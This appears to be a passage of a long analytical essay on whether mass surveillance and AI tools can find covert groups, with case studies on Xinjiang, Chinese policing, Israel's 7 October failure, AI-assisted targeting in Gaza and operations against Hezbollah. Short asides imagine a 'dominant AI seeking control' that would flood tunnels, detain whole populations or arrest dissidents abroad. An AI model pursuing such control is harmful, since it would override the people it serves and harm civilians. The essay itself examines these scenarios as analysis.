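The campaign as a whole probably reduced attacks. The drop is probably too large to be luck. If attacks had continued at even one a year, the chance of none in three years would have been about 5%, and the quiet has lasted much longer than that. Censorship may explain part of the drop, since the government tightly controls information about violence in the region. But an attack on the scale of the 2014 Urumqi market bombing, which killed 39 people, would have been hard to conceal for years.

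It is much harder to credit the software with this. Reported violence had already fallen by 2016. Chen Quanguo became the region's party secretary that August, and the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 security jobs advertised over the next twelve months. The authorities also confiscated passports, put small police stations on street corners and sent officials to stay in Muslim families' homes. Any of these measures could have stopped an attack without a prediction from the software.

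Internment alone could have disrupted most small groups. ICIJ reports that police in some villages had orders to round up nearly 40% of the adults. If police had chosen them at random, a group of five plotters in such a village would have had about a 92% chance of losing at least one member (1 − 0.6⁵).

A million detainees out of Xinjiang's 13 million people is about 8%. If they were chosen at random, a group of five plotters would have only a one-in-three chance of losing a member. But even a poor predictor would be enough to catch someone from most groups. If plotters were five times as likely as the average person to be detained, 91% of such groups would lose someone. With 1,000 plotters in the region, about 385 would be among the million detainees, a precision of 0.04%. The authorities would be holding roughly 2,600 people for every plotter they caught, an extreme version of a trade-off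 that Nick Bostrom has discussed.

These calculations assume that the members' chances of detention are independent, and losing one member doesn't always stop a plot. Still, they show that the absence of attacks is very weak evidence that anyone could tell who was dangerous. Most of what happened in Xinjiang was preventive detention, with software that helped choose the detainees and made the choice look scientific.

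Internment in Northern Ireland seems to have increased support for the IRA. Britain interned about 2,000 people over four years, roughly 0.1% of the population, and left their friends and relatives free to protest or join an armed group. In Xinjiang, the Chinese government detained a far larger share of the people it feared and watched the rest much more closely. Resentment there may be just as great, but those who feel it have had little chance to organise.

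Critics of the government's account also doubt that preventing violence was the main aim. A government white paper of March 2019 reported the arrest of nearly 13,000 terrorists since 2014, about one for every 77 people in the camps if the camps held a million. That figure is hard to interpret, because Chinese law treats "abnormal" beards and some names for babies as signs of extremism. Human Rights Watch concluded from the app that collecting information about genuine terrorism was not a central goal. Under the leaked manual for the camps, detainees had to stay at least one year and earned points for "ideological transformation". If the government wanted to change the religion and loyalties of a whole people, it had little reason to worry about false positives.

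Political scientists Sheena Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici give security a larger role in *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression* (2020), arguing that Chinese leaders became alarmed by contacts between Uyghurs and militant groups in Syria and South-East Asia. ICIJ notes reports that dozens of Uyghurs had joined the Islamic State. Both motives may have contributed, but fear of dozens or even thousands of people abroad does not explain why the authorities detained women for telephoning their sisters.

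The harm to everyone else was enormous. Former detainees have described beatings, rape and deaths from lack of medical care, and many people went from the camps to factories where officials still watched them. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. The government announced in December 2019 that all trainees had "graduated", but Xinjiang's prosecutors reported charging more than 540,000 people between 2017 and 2021, so prisons partly replaced the camps.

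### Facial recognition and protest

Police elsewhere in China use similar technology without mass internment, so the technology's own effect is easier to see there. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the best statistical evidence that the technology helps the government keep control. They took 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from an international database of news reports. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as threats of a boycott. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI.

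A simple comparison of places with more and less AI could make AI appear to cause the unrest it was meant to prevent, because local governments buy more of it after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, AI purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. An algorithm picked out the conditions, such as combinations of thunder, visibility and rain, that best predicted local unrest on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. They then tested whether such weather led to less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI. In simplified form, their model is

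$$U_{it} = \beta_1 A_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 W_{it} + \beta_3\,(W_{it}\times A_{i,t-1}) + \text{controls}$$

Here *U* is the amount of unrest in prefecture *i* during quarter *t*, *W* is how favourable the weather was to unrest, and *A* is the stock of police AI at the end of the previous quarter, all in standard deviations. The coefficient *β*₃ measures how much AI weakens the effect of the weather. The estimates were 0.92 for *β*₂ and −0.23 for *β*₃, so one standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of unrest-prone weather by about a quarter. Combining AI with high-resolution cameras had a larger effect, but cameras alone had no detectable effect. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks also had no detectable effect, which suggests that the result is not just due to some prefectures being richer or better run.

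The design is clever, but the result is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Although the weather is random, the purchases are not, so prefectures with more police AI may differ in some way that the controls missed. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Even a much larger effect would be weak evidence about covert groups. A protest needs many people to gather in public, where cameras can identify them. Someone who fears losing a job may stay at home, and each absence makes the protest smaller and riskier for the others. Police can also use the technology afterwards, as they did to trace people who had joined the November 2022 protests against Covid restrictions. A covert group does not need strangers to join it or good weather for a crowd, and an attacker who expects to die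 has no reason to fear being recognised by a camera.

### The projector in Chongqing

On 29 August 2025, five days before a large military parade in Beijing, slogans calling for the overthrow of the Communist Party appeared on a tower in Chongqing, a city with an exceptionally dense camera network. They stayed up for 50 minutes, according to Human Rights Watch's *China's Military Pageantry Masks Popular Discontent* (2025). Police traced the projector to a hotel room but found nobody there when they burst in. Chen reports in *Chinese man staged rare protest before big military parade* that a post with footage of the slogans reached 18 million views on X.

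The man responsible, Qi Hong, started planning in July, according to the German broadcaster DW. He took his wife and two children to Britain before the protest and switched on the projector from abroad. Police then turned to his relatives in China. Qi says the Chinese authorities also froze his bank accounts, according to UDN's *重慶標語主事者戚洪 遭親中政權口譯員斥責*, a Taiwanese summary of a May 2026 *Guardian* article.

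The police found the room within the hour, and could easily have found Qi had he still been in China. But they had no warning of his intentions, though the method had been used before. China Digital Times, a site that tracks Chinese censorship, reports that Qi took inspiration from a remote projection in the city of Jinan in February 2023. He also named Peng Lifa, who hung protest banners from a Beijing bridge in 2022, days before a party congress. The site's list of protests from August 2025 includes people who stood alone with signs in Kunming and Suzhou.

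Qi's protest was easy to hide because a hotel booking and a projector are ordinary, while a bomb needs materials that sellers and police look out for. Outsiders also hear about protests that take place but seldom about those that police prevent. Qi's success therefore does not show that Chinese surveillance usually fails against individuals.

Surveillance deters people partly because they expect to be punished, and Qi avoided most of the punishment by leaving the country. A dominant AI with worldwide reach could have arrested him in Britain. But to keep the slogans off the building, it would have had to understand his plan beforehand or treat every unattended projector as suspicious.

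### Attacks by individuals

On 11 November 2024 a 62-year-old man, Fan Weiqiu, drove into people exercising at a sports centre in Zhuhai, in southern China, and killed 35. Police said he was angry about his divorce settlement. Five days later a 21-year-old former student killed eight people with a knife at a vocational college in Wuxi, apparently because he had failed his exams and resented his pay as an intern. Three days later a driver injured 30 people outside a primary school in Changde.

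The BBC counted 19 attacks on strangers in China in 2024 that killed 63 people, compared with three to five attacks a year from 2019 to 2023. The real numbers may be higher. After the attack in Zhuhai, police took about a day to announce the death toll while censors removed videos of the scene, and attacks with fewer victims are easier to conceal.

Neither the Zhuhai nor the Wuxi attacker is known to have had accomplices or belonged to a political organisation. One used a car and the other a knife, which millions of people own. The authorities may have had a record of Fan's divorce dispute, but more than two million couples divorce in China every year.

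After the Zhuhai attack, Xi Jinping told officials to prevent such attacks by dealing with risks and disputes early. Local governments began looking for people who might want "revenge on society". One official label, the "four withouts and five losses", covers people without a spouse, children, a job or property, and people who have lost money on investments, fallen out with others or become mentally ill. Officials visited some of these people, offered to mediate disputes and monitored those who worried them.

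The profile is plausible, but far too many people fit it. Suppose it covers 1% of China's roughly 1.1 billion adults, and that all 19 attackers of 2024 fitted it. Officials would have had to watch 11 million people, about 580,000 for each attacker. In Xinjiang the authorities responded to similar uncertainty by locking people up. They have not tried to intern every lonely or indebted person in China, and doing so would damage the economy and the party's support far more.

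Visits and mediation may prevent some attacks, because help with a debt or a family dispute can remove a motive even if nobody knows who would have become violent. Strict gun laws probably save more lives, since they limit what an attacker can do even if nobody has identified him. There is no reliable public count of attacks since the screening began, so it is hard to tell whether the screening has worked.

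### Language models in Chinese policing

The platform that Human Rights Watch studied was crude, and the officers using it had too little time to investigate its alerts. Language models could help with both problems, for instance by comparing each suspect's explanation with other records.

Evidence that Chinese police already use language models for surveillance is limited. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned users who were working on an AI tool to monitor Western social media for posts about Chinese politics, including calls for protest. The users' documents claimed that the tool sent reports to Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI said that another user, apparently connected to a government body, had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of movements by "high-risk" Uyghurs. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone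 had built it.

In a third case, from February 2026, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a large operation to harass critics of the government, including people abroad. The reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and mentioned Chinese AI models. OpenAI can see only what people type into its own products, so these cases are probably a small part of what Chinese agencies do with AI. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, described Chinese work on language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, partly to monitor public opinion.

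These cases are about monitoring opinion, travel and critics, which are much easier to find than a few people who are trying to hide. They are not evidence that police in China have used a language model to stop a violent plot, although they seldom disclose how they learn of one.

If officials treat having a relative abroad or past religious study as grounds for detention, software that analyses more information about people will find more people to detain. A more capable system could have made Xinjiang's detentions more accurate, for example by recognising that the four foreign calls came from the woman's sister. But the officials who questioned her already knew that, and they held her because her sister lived abroad. The Aksu list also includes a man detained for studying the Quran in the 1980s.

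## Gaza: the attack of 7 October 2023 and AI-assisted targeting

Few populations outside Xinjiang have been watched more closely than the roughly 2.3 million Palestinians who lived in the Gaza Strip in 2023. The territory is about 41 kilometres long and at most 12 wide. Israel had fitted the border fence with many sensors and controlled the airspace and the coast. Its intelligence services, among the most capable in the world, could intercept much of the territory's telephone traffic.

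Hamas, the Islamist movement that had governed Gaza since 2007, ran ministries, a police force and an army of tens of thousands, so it was far too large and visible to count as a covert group. But it kept the date of its attack on Israel, 7 October 2023, secret from all but very few of its members. That morning some 5,500 attackers crossed into Israel through 114 breaches in the fence, according to the news agency JNS, under cover of 3,889 rockets. They killed about 1,200 people, mostly civilians, and took 251 hostages.

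### The plan Israel already had

Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for Israeli military intelligence, had obtained Hamas's invasion plan more than a year before the attack. Analysts turned it into a report in 2022 and named it "Jericho Wall". According to the news site Israel National News, the document described 4,000 attackers overwhelming the division that guarded the Gaza border and pushing on to Israeli cities. But officers could not tell whether it was a concrete plan or only an idea, and they treated it as something Hamas hoped to be able to do one day. In November 2022 the army still assumed that Hamas could send about 70 people across the border.

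The report reached few of the people who could have acted on it. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* says the army's Operations Directorate discussed it only twice in 2022 and added no defences. Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*, citing a classified inquiry, reports that the head of the operations division was never briefed on it. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, first heard of the plan two weeks after the war began, although he had previously led military intelligence.

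Some people inside the system did believe it. A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, known publicly as "V.", warned senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack that this was "no longer a plan only on paper". One lieutenant colonel answered V.'s warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me", according to the American research institute IDA. JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026) reports that the army's new chief of staff gave V. a certificate of appreciation in October 2026, when the army concluded its investigations.

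Senior officers discounted the plan because they thought they understood what Hamas wanted. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) quotes the army's own summary, which attributes the failure to an assumption that Hamas neither wanted a large war nor was preparing for one. Israeli intelligence believed that Hamas cared more about governing Gaza, and Hamas used deception to reinforce this belief. Israel also thought that a short war in May 2021 had deterred Hamas, but according to DW, Hamas felt encouraged because it had won support in the region without provoking a major ground invasion.

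This was a mistake about intention. Armies write many plans they never carry out, so having a copy of one is only moderate evidence that an attack is coming, and this plan gave no date.

### The night before

Israeli intelligence noticed that Hamas had activated a few Israeli SIM cards on 4 October and about 20 on 5 October, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad, which summarised a Ynet investigation. More signs appeared from about nine in the evening on 6 October. The best known was that dozens of Israeli SIM cards were activated in phones held by Hamas's elite force. These cards would work once the attackers had crossed the border. The authorities did not clear the other signs for publication until November 2026. Fabian's *IDF identified Deif, other top Hamas commanders entering tunnels* describes operatives uncovering the shafts of rocket launchers, movements among anti-tank units,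 and commanders going underground. Around midnight the army learned that Hamas had activated an emergency bunker for Muhammad Deif, the head of its military wing. A drone flew over from the West Bank to check whether Deif was there, but the check was inconclusive.

Each sign had an innocent explanation. Hamas had activated SIM cards before without attacking, and other signs that night suggested routine activity. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that the warnings did not trigger even the lowest level of intelligence alert. The army left 671 soldiers guarding the border over a religious holiday, and 157 of them died in the fighting.

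A simple calculation shows what officers lose by explaining signs away one at a time. Suppose each of the five signs was three times as likely on the night before an attack as on any other night, and that they were independent. Then

$$\text{odds after the signs} = \text{odds before the signs} \times 3^5$$

and 3⁵ is 243. If officers had put the chance of a mass attack on any given night at one in 5,000, or about once in 14 years, the five signs together would have raised it to about 5%. That is too low to justify starting a war but easily high enough to recall soldiers from leave. If they had taken Jericho Wall seriously and started from one in 500, the answer would have been about one in three.

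The signs were not fully independent, though. Officers thought Hamas had heard that the Israeli cabinet was considering assassinating its leaders. Fear of assassination could have both sent Deif into his bunker and put the rocket crews on alert, so the five signs were weaker evidence than multiplying them implies. The army's investigators concluded that a single officer who saw the full picture would probably have issued an alert, but for a limited attack rather than an all-out war.

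No one had that picture. Different officers received different fragments, and the operations chief heard of unusual activity only at 2:30 a.m. The BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians* reports that officers failed to raise the alert partly because they wanted to protect valuable sources. They feared that Hamas, which watched Israeli troop movements, would notice reinforcements and work out that its secret activity had been detected. British handlers had reasoned similarly about Stakeknife. The inquiry into the 7 October attack found that the Israeli army could have improved its readiness without exposing its sources.

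### What Israel did not collect

In November 2025 an expert panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman published its review of the army's 25 inquiries. It concluded, in a passage quoted by JNS, that the surprise did not come from "a lack of information—quite the opposite". That is right about the plan and the warnings, but there were also serious gaps in what Israel collected.

For years Unit 8200 had concentrated on senior Hamas leaders, and its policy was not to actively monitor lower-ranking commanders or fighters. The army's investigators described the unit as deaf and blind before and after the attack. Hamas first told dozens of its members about the attack, then hundreds by Friday evening and thousands overnight. Israeli intelligence was not listening to calls like those of one captured attacker, who said he had telephoned his family to say goodbye and later called his commander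 to say he was going back for the grenade launcher he had forgotten.

An important warning system also failed, according to El Balad. Officers in Unit 8200 discovered the fault at about 11:22 p.m., and it lasted until about 5:30 a.m. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic intelligence agency, listed a weak network of informers in Gaza among the causes in its own inquiry, which Michigan Public (2025) summarised.

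Both kinds of failure came from the expectation that there would be no war. People who held it had little reason to listen to thousands of ordinary fighters, and without those conversations they had less evidence that might have changed their minds. Software that transcribed and read every call in Gaza would probably have detected something that night, once thousands of people knew. It could have given the army several hours' warning, enough to save many lives. It would have had much less evidence to find in the preceding weeks, when only a small circle knew and its members were careful. A group that stays at a few dozen people and never has to summon an army would not create that late opportunity for detection.

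It is also uncertain whether officers would have believed the software, since they already had V. and the plan. They could have used a system that raised its own alerts, but they would have judged those alerts against the same history of SIM cards being activated when no attack had followed.

The politicians' part in the failure is less clear, because the army investigated only itself. Israeli and American media reported in September and October 2026 that the leaders of the Emirates and Egyptian intelligence had warned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu of an attack. Netanyahu denies it. He had refused to appoint a state commission of inquiry, according to The Irish Times' *Netanyahu faces fresh scrutiny over pre-October 7th warnings* (2026).

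### Lavender and the Gospel

After the attack, Israel decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. In earlier wars, officers had prepared a few dozen such targets individually. Now they needed tens of thousands of names, and they had not been tracking junior fighters.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call, reported that the army solved this with a machine-learning system of that name. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to choose targets during the war. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their account, but parts of it match what Israeli officers had described in public.

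Lavender learned from records of known members of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then used data from Israel's mass surveillance to search for similar people, giving almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target, and at its peak the system marked 37,000 people. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200 described a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. Its inputs would include phone contacts, social media connections, photographs and battlefield information. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses, could raise a person's score.

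Human Rights Watch (2024) says the method was probably "positive unlabelled learning". The training data contains some confirmed members and many more people whose status is unknown, and the software has to infer what separates the two. The NSA's engineers tried something similar with seven courier phones in Pakistan, but Israel had far more confirmed examples.

A second system, the Gospel, recommended buildings and other structures as targets, including military sites, tunnels, the family homes of suspected fighters, and "power targets", civilian buildings that the army reportedly attacked to pressure Hamas through the population. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that such a system had produced 100 a day. A third system, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people's phones and alerted officers when those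 people entered their homes. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army used a tool that did this.

About two weeks into the war, officers checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Abraham's sources said the army then allowed officers to act on the list without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to confirm from the voice that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. At that speed, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

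Taipale's staged screening needs a much stronger second test than a check of someone's sex, which could correct the mistake when a woman was wrongly marked but not when a man was.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the *Guardian*. The army said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described the supposed system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders had to weigh the expected harm to civilians in each case.

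All of this is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture in which the head of data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021. The army may have meant that the tool only assisted analysts, who made the decision. The more important disagreement is about how thoroughly the analysts checked the tool's output. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot settle that disagreement without access to the army.

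### How many people were wrongly marked

If 10% of the 37,000 marks were wrong, the army had marked 3,700 people who belonged to neither armed group. This estimate is rough. With a sample of 300, for example, the margin of error would run from about 2,400 to about 5,000 people.

The definition of an error matters more. One of Abraham's sources said that the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers, whom the source did not consider fighters. A check that accepted any affiliation with Hamas as correct would not have counted flagging such people as an error. Officers also lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and the system then flagged more police and rescue workers. The 90% figure may therefore describe a stricter list than the one officers later used.

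Another common error occurred after the scoring. A fighter might give his phone to a son or brother, and the tracking software would then direct a bomb to the wrong man. The 10% figure may not include these cases.

Even so, 90% precision is far higher than the roughly 1% that the NSA's courier search might have achieved, mostly because the base rate was higher. An Israeli intelligence database later listed 47,653 active members of the two armed groups. That is about 2% of Gaza's population, roughly 2,000 times the base rate in the example of 3,000 plotters among 300 million people. If that list was accurate, Lavender's 33,300 correct marks give a detection rate of 70%, and its 3,700 errors give a false-positive rate of only 0.16%. The table applies these two rates to a hypothetical covert group of 100 people in Gaza.

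| Group | Members | Members marked | Other people marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both armed groups | 47,653 | 33,300 | 3,700 | 90% |
| A covert group | 100 | 70 | about 3,800 | 1.8% |

The same software would thus go from being right 90% of the time to being right 2% of the time. It would probably do even worse, because such a small group would provide few known members to train it on. But finding 70 of 100 members would break up most groups, if the watcher were willing to detain or kill 3,800 other people as well.

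### Named fighters and total deaths

Strikes on correctly identified targets could also kill people who had nothing to do with Hamas. Abraham's sources said that the army preferred to bomb junior fighters at home, often at night with unguided bombs, because it could find them most easily there. Two said that in the first weeks it permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter. The sources said it accepted more than 100 for some senior commanders. In its statement, the IDF denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes and said that it did not carry out strikes when it expected excessive civilian harm.

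+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an August 2025 investigation with Local Call and the *Guardian*, compared the army's intelligence database with the Gaza health ministry's death count, using figures from May 2025. The database recorded 8,900 named fighters as certainly dead (7,330) or probably dead (1,570). The ministry had counted 53,000 deaths. If that count included all 8,900, 83% of the dead were not on the army's list of fighters.

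That is not quite the share of civilians, because the database left out fighters whom the army had killed but could not name, and people who took up arms without joining either group. Halevi had claimed in January 2025 that Israel had killed 20,000 militants, which would mean that about 62% of the dead were civilians. But intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that field commanders reported inflated numbers, and one said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". The health ministry's total was probably too low, so the civilian share could be higher.

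The army did not dispute the findings in its first response. Three weeks later, after the *Guardian* asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to rephrase its answer and called the figures incorrect, but gave no alternative figures.

None of this measures Lavender's accuracy, because people also died in ground fighting and in strikes that had nothing to do with it. The database better illustrates the difference between identifying people and locating them. After 19 months of war, the army had recorded fewer than one in five of the people on its list as killed. It listed about 750 senior Hamas members and thought it had killed 100 to 300 of them. Some of the others on the full list were in Israeli prisons or badly wounded, but tens of thousands were probably still at large in a territory smaller than many cities.

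### The search for Yahya Sinwar and the hostages

Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas in Gaza, was the man Israel most wanted to find. Israel had held him in prison for more than twenty years, so it knew his face, voice and fingerprints. It set up a special team to look for him, and the United States helped. Sinwar stayed largely underground and avoided electronic communication.

On 16 October 2024, soldiers from a training brigade came across three armed men in Rafah, in southern Gaza. One of them ran into a damaged building, where a drone filmed him sitting wounded in an armchair. The soldiers then killed him with tank fire without knowing who he was. The next day, soldiers searching the building noticed that the body looked like Sinwar, and tests confirmed that it was him.

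Luck played a large part, but the search had helped. The army had been destroying tunnels and moving into one area after another, so Sinwar had fewer places to hide and was more likely to run into a patrol. Intelligence also found other leaders, including Deif, who had survived several earlier attempts before an air strike killed him in July 2024. Gaza's health ministry said the strike killed at least 90 people in all. Sinwar's case therefore gives little idea of how often such searches fail, but it shows that one man whom a powerful state already knows well can avoid it for a year within a few kilometres of its soldiers.

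Hamas and its allies also hid hostages in tunnels and private homes for up to two years. Israeli forces rescued eight of them alive. About 160 others came home alive through negotiated releases, the last 20 in October 2025. The *New York Times* reported in March 2024 that the Israeli army had introduced facial recognition in Gaza partly to look for hostages. The system wrongly flagged the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha as a wanted man, and soldiers detained him for two days.

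These numbers understate what Israeli intelligence knew. Officials sometimes had a good idea where hostages were but thought the guards would kill them before soldiers could reach them. Commandos prepared for weeks before rescuing four people from two flats in the Nuseirat refugee camp in June 2024. Gaza's health ministry said the operation killed more than 270 Palestinians, while Israel put casualties below 100. Hamas then gave its guards new instructions in case troops approached, though it announced this only in September. In late August, guards in a Rafah tunnel killed six hostages as soldiers worked nearby. The army said it had not known exactly where they were.

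Israeli soldiers could fail to recognise hostages even in plain sight. In December 2023 they shot dead three hostages who had escaped and were approaching them with a white cloth on a stick.

Concern for the hostages also limited the use of force. For most of the war the army kept ground troops out of parts of central Gaza, including the town of Deir al-Balah, partly because it believed hostages were there. In August 2025 its chief of staff warned the government that occupying Gaza City would endanger the surviving hostages. A dominant AI seeking control might not care about hostages. It could then collapse or flood every tunnel, or move the whole population through checkpoints and detain everyone it could not clear. Either approach would require much less skill at finding people.

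But this is a difference of degree, because Israel showed limited restraint toward everyone else. According to local authorities, the war had killed more than 77,000 people in Gaza by October 2026, about one in 30 of its pre-war population.

### Hamas in late 2026

Hamas survived as an organisation. Israel National News' *80,000 operatives* (2026) reports an Israeli assessment that all of its ministries and 22 municipalities are working again. La Notizia's *Hamas ricostruisce il suo potere a Gaza* gives the assessment's figures as about 30,000 armed members and 50,000 civilian officials. Hamas formally dissolved its government in July and agreed to hand over to a committee of Palestinian technocrats, but by mid-November the committee had not managed to enter Gaza. Israel controls about two thirds of the territory, but most of the population lives in the rest, where Hamas still collects taxes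 and keeps order.

Hamas survived in large part by replacing its losses. American intelligence estimated that it had recruited 15,000 people during the war, about twice the number of members listed as killed in Israel's database. The killing may have driven some of them to join, as internment did for the IRA, and Hamas could also offer wages in a ruined economy. The number of armed members is therefore a poor measure of how well they hid. A covert group of ten that lost five members could not recruit openly to replace them.

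Hamas has lost much of its leadership and military strength, according to *Hamas survived Israel's military assault* (Crissy and Halabi, 2026). Gândul's *Paradoxul din Gaza* reports that the group has only a few hundred rockets left and that new recruits learn only theory because Israel would immediately strike any training in the open. Fighters reportedly receive 60% of their pay every 40 to 50 days.

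Surveillance backed by air power is suppressing some of what Hamas used to do, even though Israel has not found most of its members. The effect is strongest on operations that need thousands of trained people. *What's behind Hamas's threat, and can it strike Israel?* (Eichner and Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that Israeli officials think Hamas lacks the strength to repeat 7 October on the same scale, but could still raid a military base, abduct soldiers or attack abroad. Israeli intelligence did considerably better against Hezbollah and Iran, which it had spent years preparing to fight.

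## Israeli operations against Hezbollah and Iran, 2024 to 2026

Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement that Iran's Revolutionary Guards founded in 1982, was a much stronger enemy than Hamas. American estimates put its arsenal before the war at about 150,000 rockets, missiles and drones, according to The Fiji Times' *Nasrallah's killing reveals depth of Israel's penetration of Hezbollah*. Yet in eleven days of September 2024 Israel wounded thousands of its members and killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and other senior commanders. In June 2025 Israel killed many of Iran's top commanders and nuclear scientists, and in February 2026, with American help, it killed the country's supreme leader. These campaigns are the best recent evidence that superior intelligence can disable an organisation that hides.

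### Eighteen years of preparation

When its inconclusive 2006 war with Hezbollah ended, Israel had files on just under 200 of the group's leaders, operatives, weapons stores and missile sites. By September 2024 it had about 30,000, according to Ynet's *The senior Hezbollah official's 4 mistresses*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had recruited people who helped Hezbollah build its secret sites. In 2012 Unit 8200 obtained a large amount of information on where Hezbollah's leaders lived and hid. Before Israel killed Fuad Shukr, the group's top military commander, in July 2024, Israeli intelligence knew that he had four mistresses and had married them all in separate ceremonies.

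Hezbollah had once looked much harder to penetrate. In the Los Angeles Times article *Who is winning the intelligence war with Hezbollah?* (2010), the Israeli intelligence expert Ephraim Kam attributed this to its modest size, strict compartmentalization and religious ideology. Lebanon had recently arrested dozens of alleged Israeli spies, but the journalist Ronen Bergman said that none of them belonged to Hezbollah or was close to it.

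Hezbollah expanded after 2006 and lowered its recruitment standards when it joined the civil war in Syria, as Sewell and Abou Aljoud report for the Associated Press. The scholar Yezid Sayigh, quoted in The Jewish Chronicle, says the group "let in a lot more people than they should have". Its fighters also had to work with corrupt Syrian and Russian intelligence officers. Lebanon's economic crisis made it easier to recruit informers, and Lebanese court files describe payments of $2,500 to $20,000 for information on weapons depots and offices.

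Growth is probably only part of the explanation. Israel put far more effort into spying on Hezbollah after 2006, and it became better at hacking phones. It had also planted tracking devices on some of Hezbollah's missiles by the 2006 war, when the group was still fairly small. But a small, closed Hezbollah would have given Israel fewer people to bribe and fewer sites to record.

### The pagers and the radios

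In 2014 the Japanese company Icom stopped making a popular walkie-talkie. Unit 8200 learned that Hezbollah wanted this model for its front-line troops, so the Mossad manufactured copies with explosives in the batteries. The first reached Lebanon in 2015. Hezbollah eventually bought more than 16,000, according to CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*, which draws on interviews with two former Mossad officers. The radios fitted into combat vests that fighters wore only in battle, so the Mossad also wanted a device that fighters would carry all the time.

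As Israel got better at hacking mobile phones, Hezbollah switched more of its people to pagers, which do not reveal their location and have no microphone or camera. The Mossad exploited this precaution by setting up shell companies, obtaining a licence from the Taiwanese brand Gold Apollo and making the pagers in Israel. The saleswoman Hezbollah usually dealt with, who did not know she was working for the Mossad, offered the first batch free. By September 2024 about 5,000 were in use.

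Hezbollah's switch to pagers made its communications harder to intercept, but it required a bulk order, and Israel could find out what the group was buying and from whom. Hezbollah gave the pagers to its own members, so the Mossad could injure thousands of them without having to identify them.

The plot nearly failed. A Hezbollah technician began to suspect that the radios contained explosives, and Israel killed him in an air strike. On 11 September 2024 Israeli intelligence learned that Hezbollah might be having the pagers examined. Five days later officials told the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to "use it or lose it". The pagers exploded the next afternoon, and the radios exploded the day after.

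Hezbollah said the explosions killed 30 fighters and 12 civilians, including two children, and injured more than 3,500 people, according to the American newsroom ProPublica. The former Mossad officers told CBS News that they had calibrated the charge to hurt only the person holding the pager, but by Hezbollah's count, civilians were more than a quarter of the dead. One of the officers said that the Mossad could not use pagers again because everyone now knew the trick.

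### The killing of Nasrallah

Israeli intelligence had been following Nasrallah's movements for years, although he had rarely appeared in public since 2006 and spent much of his time in underground bunkers. For nearly two decades many people thought him virtually untouchable, according to USIP's *Nasrallah Assassination*. During the last year of his life, Israeli planners ran about 40 war games on killing him and other leaders at the same time.

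In late September 2024 the Israelis learned that Nasrallah was about to move to a bunker that would be much harder to hit. L'Orient Today reports that Israeli agents reached his current hideout during heavy bombing and installed devices there. On 27 September Israeli jets dropped as many as 80 bombs on it. Ynet reports that Nasrallah's aides had urged him to take stronger precautions, but that he did not believe Israel wanted a full-scale war.

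He misjudged his enemy's intentions, as the Israeli officers who read Hamas's invasion plan had, but he also knew little about what his enemy could see.

Hezbollah could not respond effectively. Israeli air strikes in the days after the pager attack killed more than 1,000 people in Lebanon, many of them civilians, and Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire in November.

### Hezbollah in late 2026

On 2 March 2026, two days into the American and Israeli war on Iran, Hezbollah opened fire on Israel in support of its patron. Many Israelis expected the army to "finish the job", but Israel had underestimated the group's resilience, according to The Irish Times (2026). The Israeli offensive killed more than 4,000 people and displaced a quarter of Lebanon's population, according to *Hezbollah rearming for possible renewed conflict with Israel, Lebanese sources say*, a Reuters report published by The Times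 of Israel in October.

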